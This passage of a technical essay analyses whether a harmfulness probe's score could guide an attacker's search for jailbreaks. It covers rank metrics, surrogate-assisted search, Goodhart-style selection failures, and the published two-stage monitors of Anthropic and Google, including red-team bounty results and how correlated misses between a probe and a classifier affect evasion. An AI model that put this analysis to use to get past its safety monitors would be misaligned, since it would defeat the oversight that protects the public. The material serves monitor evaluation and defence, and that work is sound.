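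Tau is 1 for the surrogate that was always too high, 0.33 for the other, and about 0 for a surrogate that guesses. If there are no ties and a share p of the pairs agree, tau equals 2p − 1, so an accuracy of 0.57 corresponds to a tau of 0.14 and an accuracy of 0.7 to a tau of 0.4. *Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function* (Akimoto, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a family of evolutionary algorithms keeps improving on average if tau is close enough to 1. In this proof, tau is calculated over the candidates the search is currently producing, not over the whole search space.

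In *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Garai and Samui (2026) studied how errors that differ between candidates affect tau in a search for neural networks small enough to run on microcontrollers. To save time, a search can train each candidate only briefly before rating it. Brief training can reverse the order of two candidates, because small networks may look weaker than they are and large ones stronger.

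Garai and Samui designed a short training procedure, guided by a pretrained "teacher" network, to reduce this tilt. It reached a tau of 0.74 on recognising spoken keywords and 0.62 on recognising bird calls, which means it put about 87% and 81% of pairs in the right order. When the teacher was selectively weak, the errors varied more between candidates and tau fell to 0.41.

Some algorithms measure tau during the search and use it to decide how long to go without checking. Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, describe one that evaluates a whole generation with the true objective, compares the results with the surrogate's predictions, and sets the number of unchecked generations that follow:

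| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Generations on the surrogate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 87.5% or more | 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 80% to 87.5% | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 72.5% to 80% | 1 |
| Below 0.45 | Below 72.5% | 0 |

This rule would reject a surrogate with an accuracy of 0.57 outright. The extra caution is reasonable, since a real neural network repeats its mistakes until somebody retrains it. But a threshold on tau only determines when to stop using a surrogate and can't improve it, and the search did not perform well. The algorithm did not significantly outperform any of four established methods on any of 24 test functions. On a five-variable Rastrigin function, it reached the target in none of 15 runs, while the standard algorithm without a surrogate succeeded in all 15. Zim and Holeňa suspect that the surrogate had too little data for such a complicated function.

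Tau also gives every pair the same weight. The surrogate with a dent at x = 3 has a tau of 0.33, the same as the less accurate ranking of the car designs. But the car surrogate ranked the best candidate first, and the dented surrogate did not. That difference matters more when a search keeps only the top-ranked candidate.

### What AUROC leaves out

Studies of probes commonly report AUROC, which is a kind of rank agreement too. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) gives the standard formula, which counts a tie as half. For a harmfulness probe, it is

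AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ · P(scores equal)

Here P is the probability over pairs of one harmful and one harmless example, each chosen at random. The formula never compares two harmful examples, so AUROC doesn't measure whether the probe ranks them sensibly.

For example, suppose an artificial probe's scores before the sigmoid are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless texts and 2.33 for harmful ones. The difference between a random harmful text's score and a random harmless one's then has a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. This difference is positive with a probability of 95%, so the AUROC is 0.95, which most people would consider good.

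But among texts of the same class, the score does not depend on how harmful a text is, so using this probe to guide a search among them is no better than choosing at random. Someone who uses the score to guess which of two harmful texts is worse will be right half of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 harmful texts will, on average, be no worse than the other 99.

How much it helps overall depends on the mixture of candidates. Suppose the true objective is a graded measure of harm that puts every harmful text above every harmless one, and a search has 20 candidates. If 10 of them are harmful, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed, and the probe will order about 95 of these correctly. It will also order about 45 of the other 90 correctly by luck. As the candidates become more alike, the share of mixed pairs shrinks:

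| Harmful candidates | Harmless candidates | Mixed pairs | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 74% | 0.47 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 18 | 2 | 36 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.95 in the first three rows and undefined in the last, because no pair there has one member from each class. A search that used this score might progress quickly while its candidates included both classes, then stop progressing once they all belonged to one.

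*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves a related result for scores that predict an outcome from the problem alone. Such a score can have a good AUROC across problems because it separates easy ones from hard ones, but it can't be used to choose among attempts at the same problem, because it gives them all the same value. In the paper's data, using such a score to pick an attempt was worse than keeping the original, since the alternatives were worse on average. A probe that mainly detected the topic of a request would have the same weakness when comparing different wordings of one request.

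AUROC can also hide differences between real classifiers, as *Seeing Seizures* (2026) found with models that detect seizures in rodents and grade their severity. Two of its models had almost the same AUROC for five-level grading, 0.941 and 0.939, but their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms at each level, were 0.560 and 0.657. The gap arose when the models assigned a specific grade. This case is much milder than the artificial example, because an AUROC of 0.94 means that both models ranked severity far better than chance.

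Real probes' scores are unlikely to be completely random within a class. Collu and colleagues obtained comparable results using probe scores, which would have been unlikely if the scores had not ranked the candidates usefully. The artificial example shows only that a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful ranking.

A probe with a low AUROC can still help a searcher. Suppose ten harmful texts score from 1 to 10 in order of severity, and ten harmless texts also score from 1 to 10. The AUROC is 0.5, so the probe is useless as a monitor, but it would perfectly rank texts already known to be harmful. A probe's reported AUROC, high or low, is therefore not enough to determine how much it would help a searcher.

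### What to measure instead

The relevant quantity is the rank agreement between the probe's score and the searcher's true objective, measured on the pairs that a search would have to compare. Most of these pairs consist of close variants, so the measurement should group related candidates and calculate tau within each group. High average agreement over unrelated texts could come entirely from easy comparisons between groups.

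If the true objective is simply success or failure, tau is not very informative because most pairs are tied. AUROC is then a suitable measure, provided that positive examples are those that achieve the searcher's aim, not those that merely contain harmful content, and that both examples in each pair come from the same group. These conditions change the labels and pairs used in the usual AUROC, but not its formula.

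A score can order most pairs of answers correctly and still often put a bad answer first, so rank agreement alone doesn't show that the score leads to better choices. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* also reports how often the highest-scoring of several answers to a question is correct, and treats this as the main test of whether a verifier is useful for selection. The experiment by Hanawa and colleagues suggests also comparing searches with and without the score, using the same number of true evaluations in each. Otherwise, a developer could not tell whether the search would have succeeded without the score.

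A developer can make a first estimate without running a search by having experts grade a set of harmful texts by severity and checking how closely the probe's ranking matches theirs. The set would need to include ambiguous cases like those McKenzie and colleagues discarded. However, severity only roughly approximates what an attacker wants, and the estimate applies only to texts like those in the set.

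Agreement can also change during a search. As the candidates improve, the differences between them usually shrink, so a score whose errors stay the same size will put more pairs in the wrong order. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* notes that a score with a small error across problems can still have a large error relative to the differences between attempts at one problem. A single tau from the start of a search would then overstate how useful the score is later, so tau should be measured again on later candidates.

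## What a noisy guide is worth: the mathematics of search speed and cost

The noise-to-signal ratio, θ, measures a surrogate's errors against the real differences between the candidates:

θ = (standard deviation of the surrogate's error) ÷ (standard deviation of the candidates' true values)

θ and the resources each score takes determine how much a surrogate speeds up a search and when it stops being worth using.

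### One parent, one offspring

The simplest evolutionary search keeps a single point, the parent. Each round, it takes a random step from the parent to an offspring and keeps the better of the two. Yang and Arnold (2019), in *A Surrogate Model Assisted (1+1)-ES with Increased Exploitation of the Model*, analysed this search on the sphere function, the sum of the squares of all the variables, which has its minimum of 0 at the origin. They modelled the surrogate, which stands in for the true function, as that function plus random Gaussian noise. Kayhani (2018), in *Design of a Surrogate Assisted (1 + 1)-ES*, had used the same noise model to weigh the evaluations a surrogate avoids against the poorer steps it causes.

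The search first scores each offspring with the surrogate and discards it if the score is worse than the parent's value. Otherwise, the search computes the offspring's true value and replaces the parent only if that value is better. The evaluation rate is the share of offspring that get a true evaluation. The expected gain per true evaluation is the average improvement per round divided by the evaluation rate.

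Yang and Arnold measure improvement relative to the current value of f and multiply it by half the number of variables, so that problems of different sizes are comparable. With many variables, a random step of size s then brings an improvement of about

s·z − s²/2

where z is a standard normal number that depends on how far the step happens to point towards the minimum. The second term is the loss from moving sideways. The standard deviation of the improvement is s, so θ is the surrogate's error relative to the step size.

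Without a surrogate, the best possible gain is 0.202, at a step size of 1.224. On a problem with 100 variables, each evaluation then lowers f by about 0.4% on average, so halving f takes about 170 evaluations.

Only 27% of steps of that size are improvements. A perfect surrogate would discard the other 73% before they cost anything, which raises the gain per true evaluation to 0.202 ÷ 0.27, or 0.75. A useless surrogate discards half of the offspring at random. The search then makes half as much progress per round with half as many evaluations, so the gain stays at 0.202. Yang and Arnold's formulas give these values for the same step size:

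| Noise-to-signal ratio θ | Offspring evaluated | Gain per true evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect surrogate) | 27% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.28 |
| Very large (useless surrogate) | 50% | 0.20 |

A good surrogate also lets the search take longer steps, because it rejects the many bad ones before the search tests them on the real objective. With a perfect surrogate, the gain approaches 2 as the steps get longer, which is about ten times the gain without a surrogate.

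A useless surrogate does little damage because the search checks every step before accepting it, as in the pre-selection rule that Hanawa and colleagues tested. But this assumes that the surrogate's errors are independent, which Yang and Arnold acknowledge is unrealistic when its scores are fixed. If a surrogate consistently gave low scores to the steps that lead to improvement, the search would discard them and use its evaluations on bad ones. The search would never move to a worse point, but it could stop making progress.

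### Measured speed-ups

Yang and Arnold then replaced the artificial noise with a real surrogate, a Gaussian process, which predicts a smooth function from known points. They fitted it to the search's most recent evaluations. They ran each search 101 times on functions of 2 to 16 variables. They define the speed-up as the median number of true evaluations without the surrogate divided by the median number with it.

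The surrogate made the search faster in every case. On the standard sphere function and flatter versions of it, the search was 2.5 to 6.1 times as fast with 2 variables and 1.8 to 3.4 times as fast with 16.

A second version of the search relied more heavily on the surrogate. In each round it scored 40 trial steps, averaged the ten best and considered only that average for a true evaluation. The speed-ups rose to between 3.9 and 7.0 with 2 variables and between 2.9 and 4.4 with 16. On one elongated function, the speed-up reached nearly 40. On steeper versions of the sphere function, which the Gaussian process fitted less well, speed-ups fell quickly, and the second version sometimes did worse than the first.

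### The gain from screening

The second version uses the surrogate to choose among many candidates, which is how most people would use a score that takes little compute. If the errors are Gaussian, a short derivation gives the value of that choice.

Let V be a candidate's true value, in standard deviations above the average candidate. The surrogate's score is S = V + θE, where E is an independent standard normal error. The variance of S is 1 + θ², and the correlation between score and value is

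r = 1/√(1 + θ²)

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same relation between a measure and the goal it approximates.

A high score comes partly from merit and partly from luck. For normal distributions, a candidate whose score is k standard deviations above average has an expected true value only r·k standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores is, on average, e(n) standard deviations above the mean, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. The average true value of the top-scoring candidate is therefore

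gain from screening = r · e(n)

The factor 1/√(1 + θ²) also appears in Yang and Arnold's formulas for the search with many trial steps, where it reduces how far the selected steps go towards the minimum.

A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.73, puts two pairs in three in the right order. Since e(10) is 1.54, using it to screen ten candidates gains 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations. Choosing by true values gains 0.56 with two candidates and 0.85 with three, so ten scores from this surrogate are worth slightly less than three true evaluations.

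Each additional score helps less than the one before, because e(n) grows slowly, from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, a searcher needs about 570 scores to match the best of 10 true evaluations, and about two million to match the best of 100.

### The break-even point

Let a true evaluation cost 1 and a score cost c, so the ten scores in the example cost 10c. To gain 0.77 from true evaluations alone, a searcher would have to evaluate three candidates about three-quarters of the time and two otherwise, at an average cost of 2.7. The surrogate breaks even when a score costs 0.27, about a quarter of a true evaluation. If the searcher also runs a true evaluation on the winner, the total is 10c + 1 and the break-even cost falls to 0.17.

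The calculation can also start from the cost and find the correlation that a surrogate needs. Suppose a searcher can afford three true evaluations. One option is to evaluate three candidates and take the best, which gains 0.85. The other is to spend two evaluations' worth on scores and use the third to check the winner:

| Cost of a score | Candidates scored | e(n) | Correlation needed to break even |
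|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 3.44 | 0.25 |

Reducing the compute a score takes lowers the accuracy it needs, but by less each time. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the required accuracy by only 0.06, so even a score that takes almost no compute has to be reasonably accurate to beat a few true evaluations.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far cheaper. In their model, a compound's screening result and its eventual clinical outcome follow a joint normal distribution, and they measure success by the share of selected compounds that work. Over much of the range they examined,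 changing the correlation between screening result and outcome by 0.1 affected success more than screening ten times as many compounds. When the correlation was very low, screening several orders of magnitude more compounds barely helped.

The screening formula measures average value instead of the share of successes, and its results are less lopsided. With 10 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.77. Scoring ten times as many candidates raises it to 1.25, while increasing the correlation to 0.6 raises it only to 0.92. Starting from 1,000 candidates, the same two changes give nearly equal gains of 1.93 and 1.94. Adding candidates therefore helps a small search most, but improving the score becomes relatively more useful as the search grows.

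### When a cheap source makes a search more expensive

In the screening calculation, an uninformative surrogate wastes only the effort of computing its scores. It can hinder a search more if the search uses those scores to decide where to look next.

Bayesian optimisation is a search of this kind. It fits a statistical model that predicts the objective at every point, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and uses the model to choose the next point to evaluate. The multi-fidelity version can also choose whether to evaluate the true objective or one of several approximations that take fewer resources, and it fits one model to all the results.

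In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) tested how a poor low-cost source affects the search. Each evaluation cost 1 for the true objective, a standard six-variable test function, and 0.2 for the low-cost source. When the low-cost source was a biased version of the true objective, the multi-fidelity search improved faster than a search that used the true objective alone. When it was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity search never caught up. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that it used too much of its budget establishing that the two functions were unrelated. Even when the irrelevant source cost 0.8 per evaluation, one version of the multi-fidelity search spent 82% of its budget on it.

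Their remedy runs a cautious search alongside the multi-fidelity one. The cautious search proposes the next point to evaluate with the true objective. The algorithm follows the multi-fidelity proposal only if the combined model is already fairly certain of the true value at the cautious search's point and the multi-fidelity proposal is expected to yield enough information for its cost. Otherwise, it evaluates the true objective at the cautious search's point.

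Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" bound for this method. If the budget allows one extra true evaluation, then with high probability the method's final result is worse than the ordinary search's by at most a limit that the user can tighten. The proof assumes that the objective follows a known statistical model. The limit loosens very quickly as the search gets longer, because it contains the number of variables raised to the power T + 1, where T is the number of true evaluations in the budget. With six variables, this factor is 216 for two evaluations and over 360 million for ten. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first few rounds.

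In their experiments, the method did better than the bound suggests, and it performed about as well as the ordinary search when the cheap source was irrelevant. But in one test with a very accurate cheap source, a cautious version did worse than the unprotected version.

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) varied both the cost and the accuracy of the low-fidelity source in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true objective that the source accounts for. With a cost of 0.1 and an R² above 0.9, the source reduced the cost of the search by up to 53% on one test function and 33% on another. With a cost of 0.5 and an R² below 0.75, it slightly increased the cost of the search. They recommend a source with a cost below 0.1 and an R² above 0.8.

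An R² of 0.8 implies a correlation of at least 0.89, about twice what the break-even table requires at a cost of 0.1. This is probably because the table compares the surrogate with a blind choice of three candidates, while Bayesian optimisation learns from every true evaluation and soon has a decent predictor of its own, which a low-fidelity source has to improve on. *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024) varied correlation and cost on two synthetic problems and also found that the correlation must be surprisingly high and the cost surprisingly low. In *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), most of the benefit was gone once the low-fidelity source cost half as much as the true evaluation.

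### When strong selection picks the error

All the calculations so far assume Gaussian errors, which are almost never extreme. Suppose instead that a surrogate reports the true value exactly for 999 candidates in 1,000 and adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to the remaining one. It puts about 99.9% of pairs in the right order. If the true values are standard normal and a searcher takes the candidate with the highest score, the results are:

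| Candidates scored | Chance that no score is faulty | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About 0 |

Scoring more candidates helps at first. Beyond a certain number, the list almost always contains a candidate that ranks first because of a faulty score, whatever its true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their main subject is the training of language models with imperfect reward models, but one of their theorems covers plain selection. A candidate has a true value V and a score V + X, where X is the error, and the searcher accepts only candidates that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises,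 the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of all candidates if four conditions hold:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is extreme, one very large error is almost always responsible.
- Extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Formally, the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by some power of t greater than 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

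For example, let the true value V be standard normal, and let the error X exceed t with probability 1/t³. Then X exceeds 100 about once in a million candidates, whereas V exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³. Practically every candidate that scores above 100 does so because of its error, and its true value is no better than that of a candidate picked at random.

But if the errors are independent and thin-tailed, as Gaussian errors are, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of accepted candidates rises without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a searcher who takes the best-scoring of N candidates when true values have an upper limit. As N grows, the chosen candidate's true value keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off in the intermediate case of Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, and eventually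 returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

In this model, the correlation between score and value determines how many candidates it takes for selection to fail, but not whether it eventually fails. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, results declined within 512 candidates at all six correlations tested. With a much milder heavy tail, the decline lay beyond 512 candidates, so the simulation showed only improvement.

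### Errors that depend on the true value

Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee this unless they are independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal, the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with V between −1 and 1, and all other candidates have no error. The errors average zero at every value of V, and none is heavy-tailed. Even so, the highest scores come from mediocre candidates, because only their scores can get a large boost from error, and the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to 0.

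Selection can do worse than chance. Gui and colleagues show that if the error varies most among the worst candidates, the highest scores eventually come from those candidates. In one of their simulations where selection failed this way, the score still put 83% of pairs in the right order. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true value is smallest. In that case, selection drives the true value to its minimum.

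El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure used to choose the algorithm's setting underestimated how strongly past content would shape the user's preferences. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the measure produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting produced 56,539.

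Real scores fail this way less often than the theory might suggest. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have thin tails, although one test was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues found few failures in the tail across 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 answers per question, and all of those failures were in code generation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of moderately heavy tails, picking the best of n avoids the most severe failure, in which the score rises sharply while the outputs barely change.

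A finite set of candidates can produce the same pattern without a heavy tail if one bad output has the highest score, which is the selection counterpart of a false optimum. In an exact calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n increased, then fell towards 0.10 as selection concentrated on such an output.

Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe in training. Bounding a probe's score with a sigmoid doesn't prevent it in a search that picks the highest or lowest score, because the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the candidates. The errors that matter are in the weighted sum before the sigmoid.

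### The quantities that decide a surrogate's worth

The formula for r shows how quickly a score can lose its value as the candidates become more alike. Suppose a score starts with a correlation of 0.9, so that θ is 0.48. If the spread of true values shrinks to a quarter while the error stays the same, θ rises to 1.94 and the correlation falls to 0.46. At a cost of 0.1 per score, the break-even correlation is 0.45, so the score is barely worth using. A surrogate can therefore be well worth using early in a search but not later.

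The effort needed to get a score, relative to a true evaluation, depends on who is searching. With an open-weight model, a score takes very little effort compared with a true evaluation if an expert has to judge the answer. A user who has to submit a real request to a closed service for each score spends about as much effort on the score as on the answer. In that case, even a perfectly correlated score would not save more effort than it takes in the three-evaluation example.

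Checking candidates' true values limits the damage from a surrogate's errors. When the occasionally faulty surrogate scores 10,000 candidates, about ten get faulty scores, and these take the top places. A searcher who can check only the top candidate does no better, on average, than picking at random. A searcher who can check the top 20 will almost always get past the faulty ones and find the best of the rest, which has an average true value of about 3.8. The best of 20 randomly chosen candidates would average only 1.87.

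The tail of the error distribution matters most to a searcher who selects from many candidates and can check few of them, and it is the hardest of these quantities to measure. As Gui and colleagues point out, picking the best of N depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores, so a test on 1,000 candidates can easily miss a fault that affects one in 100,000. A developer who finds good rank agreement in a small test therefore can't tell whether a much larger search would succeed, and can't count on rare errors to spoil it, since a modest number of checks may remove them.

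## Monitors in use at Anthropic and Google: the probe as one part of a system

Someone who wants harmful help from a deployed model usually has to get past more than a probe. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each published descriptions of monitoring in which a probe scores all traffic and a slower language model examines a small part of it. How much a searcher could learn about such a system from the probe's score depends on how the system divides the decision between the probe and the language model, and on how often the two make the same mistakes.

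### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system used one language model to check the user's prompts and another to check the answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Further testing showed that attackers could hide harmful content from a monitor that checked only one side of a conversation. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", a language model that checks each answer together with its prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate monitors, and most of the later work went into reducing this cost.

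In the production version, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. The probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other monitor looks at it. If the score crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second monitor, which Anthropic trained from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

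final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are taken before the sigmoid. The system refuses the request if the final score is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and two escalated exchanges each get a probe score of 2. If the classifier score for the first exchange is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier score for the second is 1, the final score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55 and the system refuses.

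Anthropic ran this system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The probe can raise this many false alarms because each one uses some computation but does not interrupt the user.

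The system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and about one-eighth as much as an intermediate version whose first stage was a small language model. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

The probe mainly reduced the computation the system needs. It does not explain why the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original 0.38%. Anthropic's rebuild of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate versions without a probe refused less than 0.04%.

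### The results of 1,700 hours of attacks

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight of a set of test questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports these results for the four systems:

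| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer monitors | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Two stages without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with a probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

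The last row has the lowest rate, but one discovery is weak evidence for ranking the systems. If the version with a probe were as vulnerable as the two-stage version without one, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns. The results are consistent with the probe version being as robust as the more expensive ones, which would be a considerable achievement at its lower cost, but they don't establish that it is more robust.

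Attackers can achieve more than the paid testers did. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google's probes monitor only the user's input for cyber misuse. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers therefore looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

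Of the two simple linear probes, the one with a plain average missed almost all long attacks, and the one with a running average raised many false alarms, since a million harmless tokens offer many chances for a stray high value. The other designs were attempts to find a middle course:

- An attention probe gives each token a learned weight before averaging.
- A MultiMax probe applies several learned scoring rules, takes the highest-scoring token under each and adds up the results.
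- A rolling attention probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
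| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error covers all the test sets, short and long, and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The linear probes had overall errors of 6.2% and 8.6%. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for further work.

According to one caption in the paper, the probes perform better than language models, but in the main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly outperform every probe. The paper also describes their performance as "comparable", which is the safer description.

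AlphaEvolve, which designed one of the probes, is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites programs and keeps the best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The designs improved less on the test data than on the data that guided the search, partly because the search had favored designs with lucky training runs. In an early run on a related task, the evaluation counted a missing response as a success, and the search exploited this until the researchers changed the metric. Both problems are common in searches that optimize an approximate objective.

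### Google's pairing of a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested the probe together with a prompted language model, using two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model to decide. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. The paper also reports that a pair can beat Flash while using roughly one-fiftieth of the compute. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy. These experiments informed the monitors that Google deployed, but the paper does not give the live system's settings.

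In Google's experiment, the probe alone decides the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and its score doesn't affect the language model's verdict on the rest. In Anthropic's system, the probe alone can clear an exchange, but every refusal also depends on the second monitor's score.

### Whether the advantage in cost holds

Later comparisons confirm that probes need far less computation than text monitors if they can reuse the model's activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested both kinds of monitor on answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The best text monitor, Qwen3Guard, had an AUROC of 0.996, and the best probe had 0.982. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a rolling probe with an AUROC of 0.971. Most of that advantage would disappear if an operator had to run the text through a separate model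 to obtain activations.

The difference in AUROC is small, but the difference at a fixed threshold is larger. Guan and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 5% of safe answers in one dataset and then applied them to another, where Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of safe answers and the probe with the best AUROC flagged 19%. The rolling probe did better when the monitors had to follow answers as the model wrote them, catching 91% of harmful answers with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95% with false alarms on 5.8%.

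Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three text monitors on long sessions in which a model used software tools. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the best text monitor caught 72.7%. When the task was only to detect whether a session contained any harm, the figures were 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe's advantage was mainly in locating the harmful passages. Alfano and colleagues had also trained the probe for this task, whereas the text monitors were prompted general-purpose models.

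The text monitors did better than the probe on other material. They separated isolated harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably when false alarms had to be rare. Each text monitor flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%.

Probes therefore use far less computation than text monitors, but the effect on a running service is less dramatic. When the probe shared a chip with Beam, output stayed within 8% of its normal level at every number of users that Alfano and colleagues tested. Neither kind of monitor is consistently more accurate. These are reasons to use a probe to select what to pass to a text monitor, as both companies did.

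### How much the probe reveals about the whole

Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of harmful requests. This is an illustration, not a model of either company's system. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = 0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Second monitor also misses what the probe missed | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|
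| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Suppose first that both monitors check every request and either can block it, so a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. An adversary who knew which requests the probe misses would still fail 19 times in 20 if the second monitor's errors were independent of the probe's, and about two times in three if the correlation between them were 0.3. If the errors were identical, the adversary would always succeed. The less the errors overlap, the worse the probe is as a surrogate for the whole system.

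A cascade is different because the second monitor checks only what the first one flags. In a strict cascade, where the second monitor's decision is final, a harmful request gets through if either monitor misses it. The last column of the table applies here, and more harmful requests get through when the two monitors' misses overlap less.

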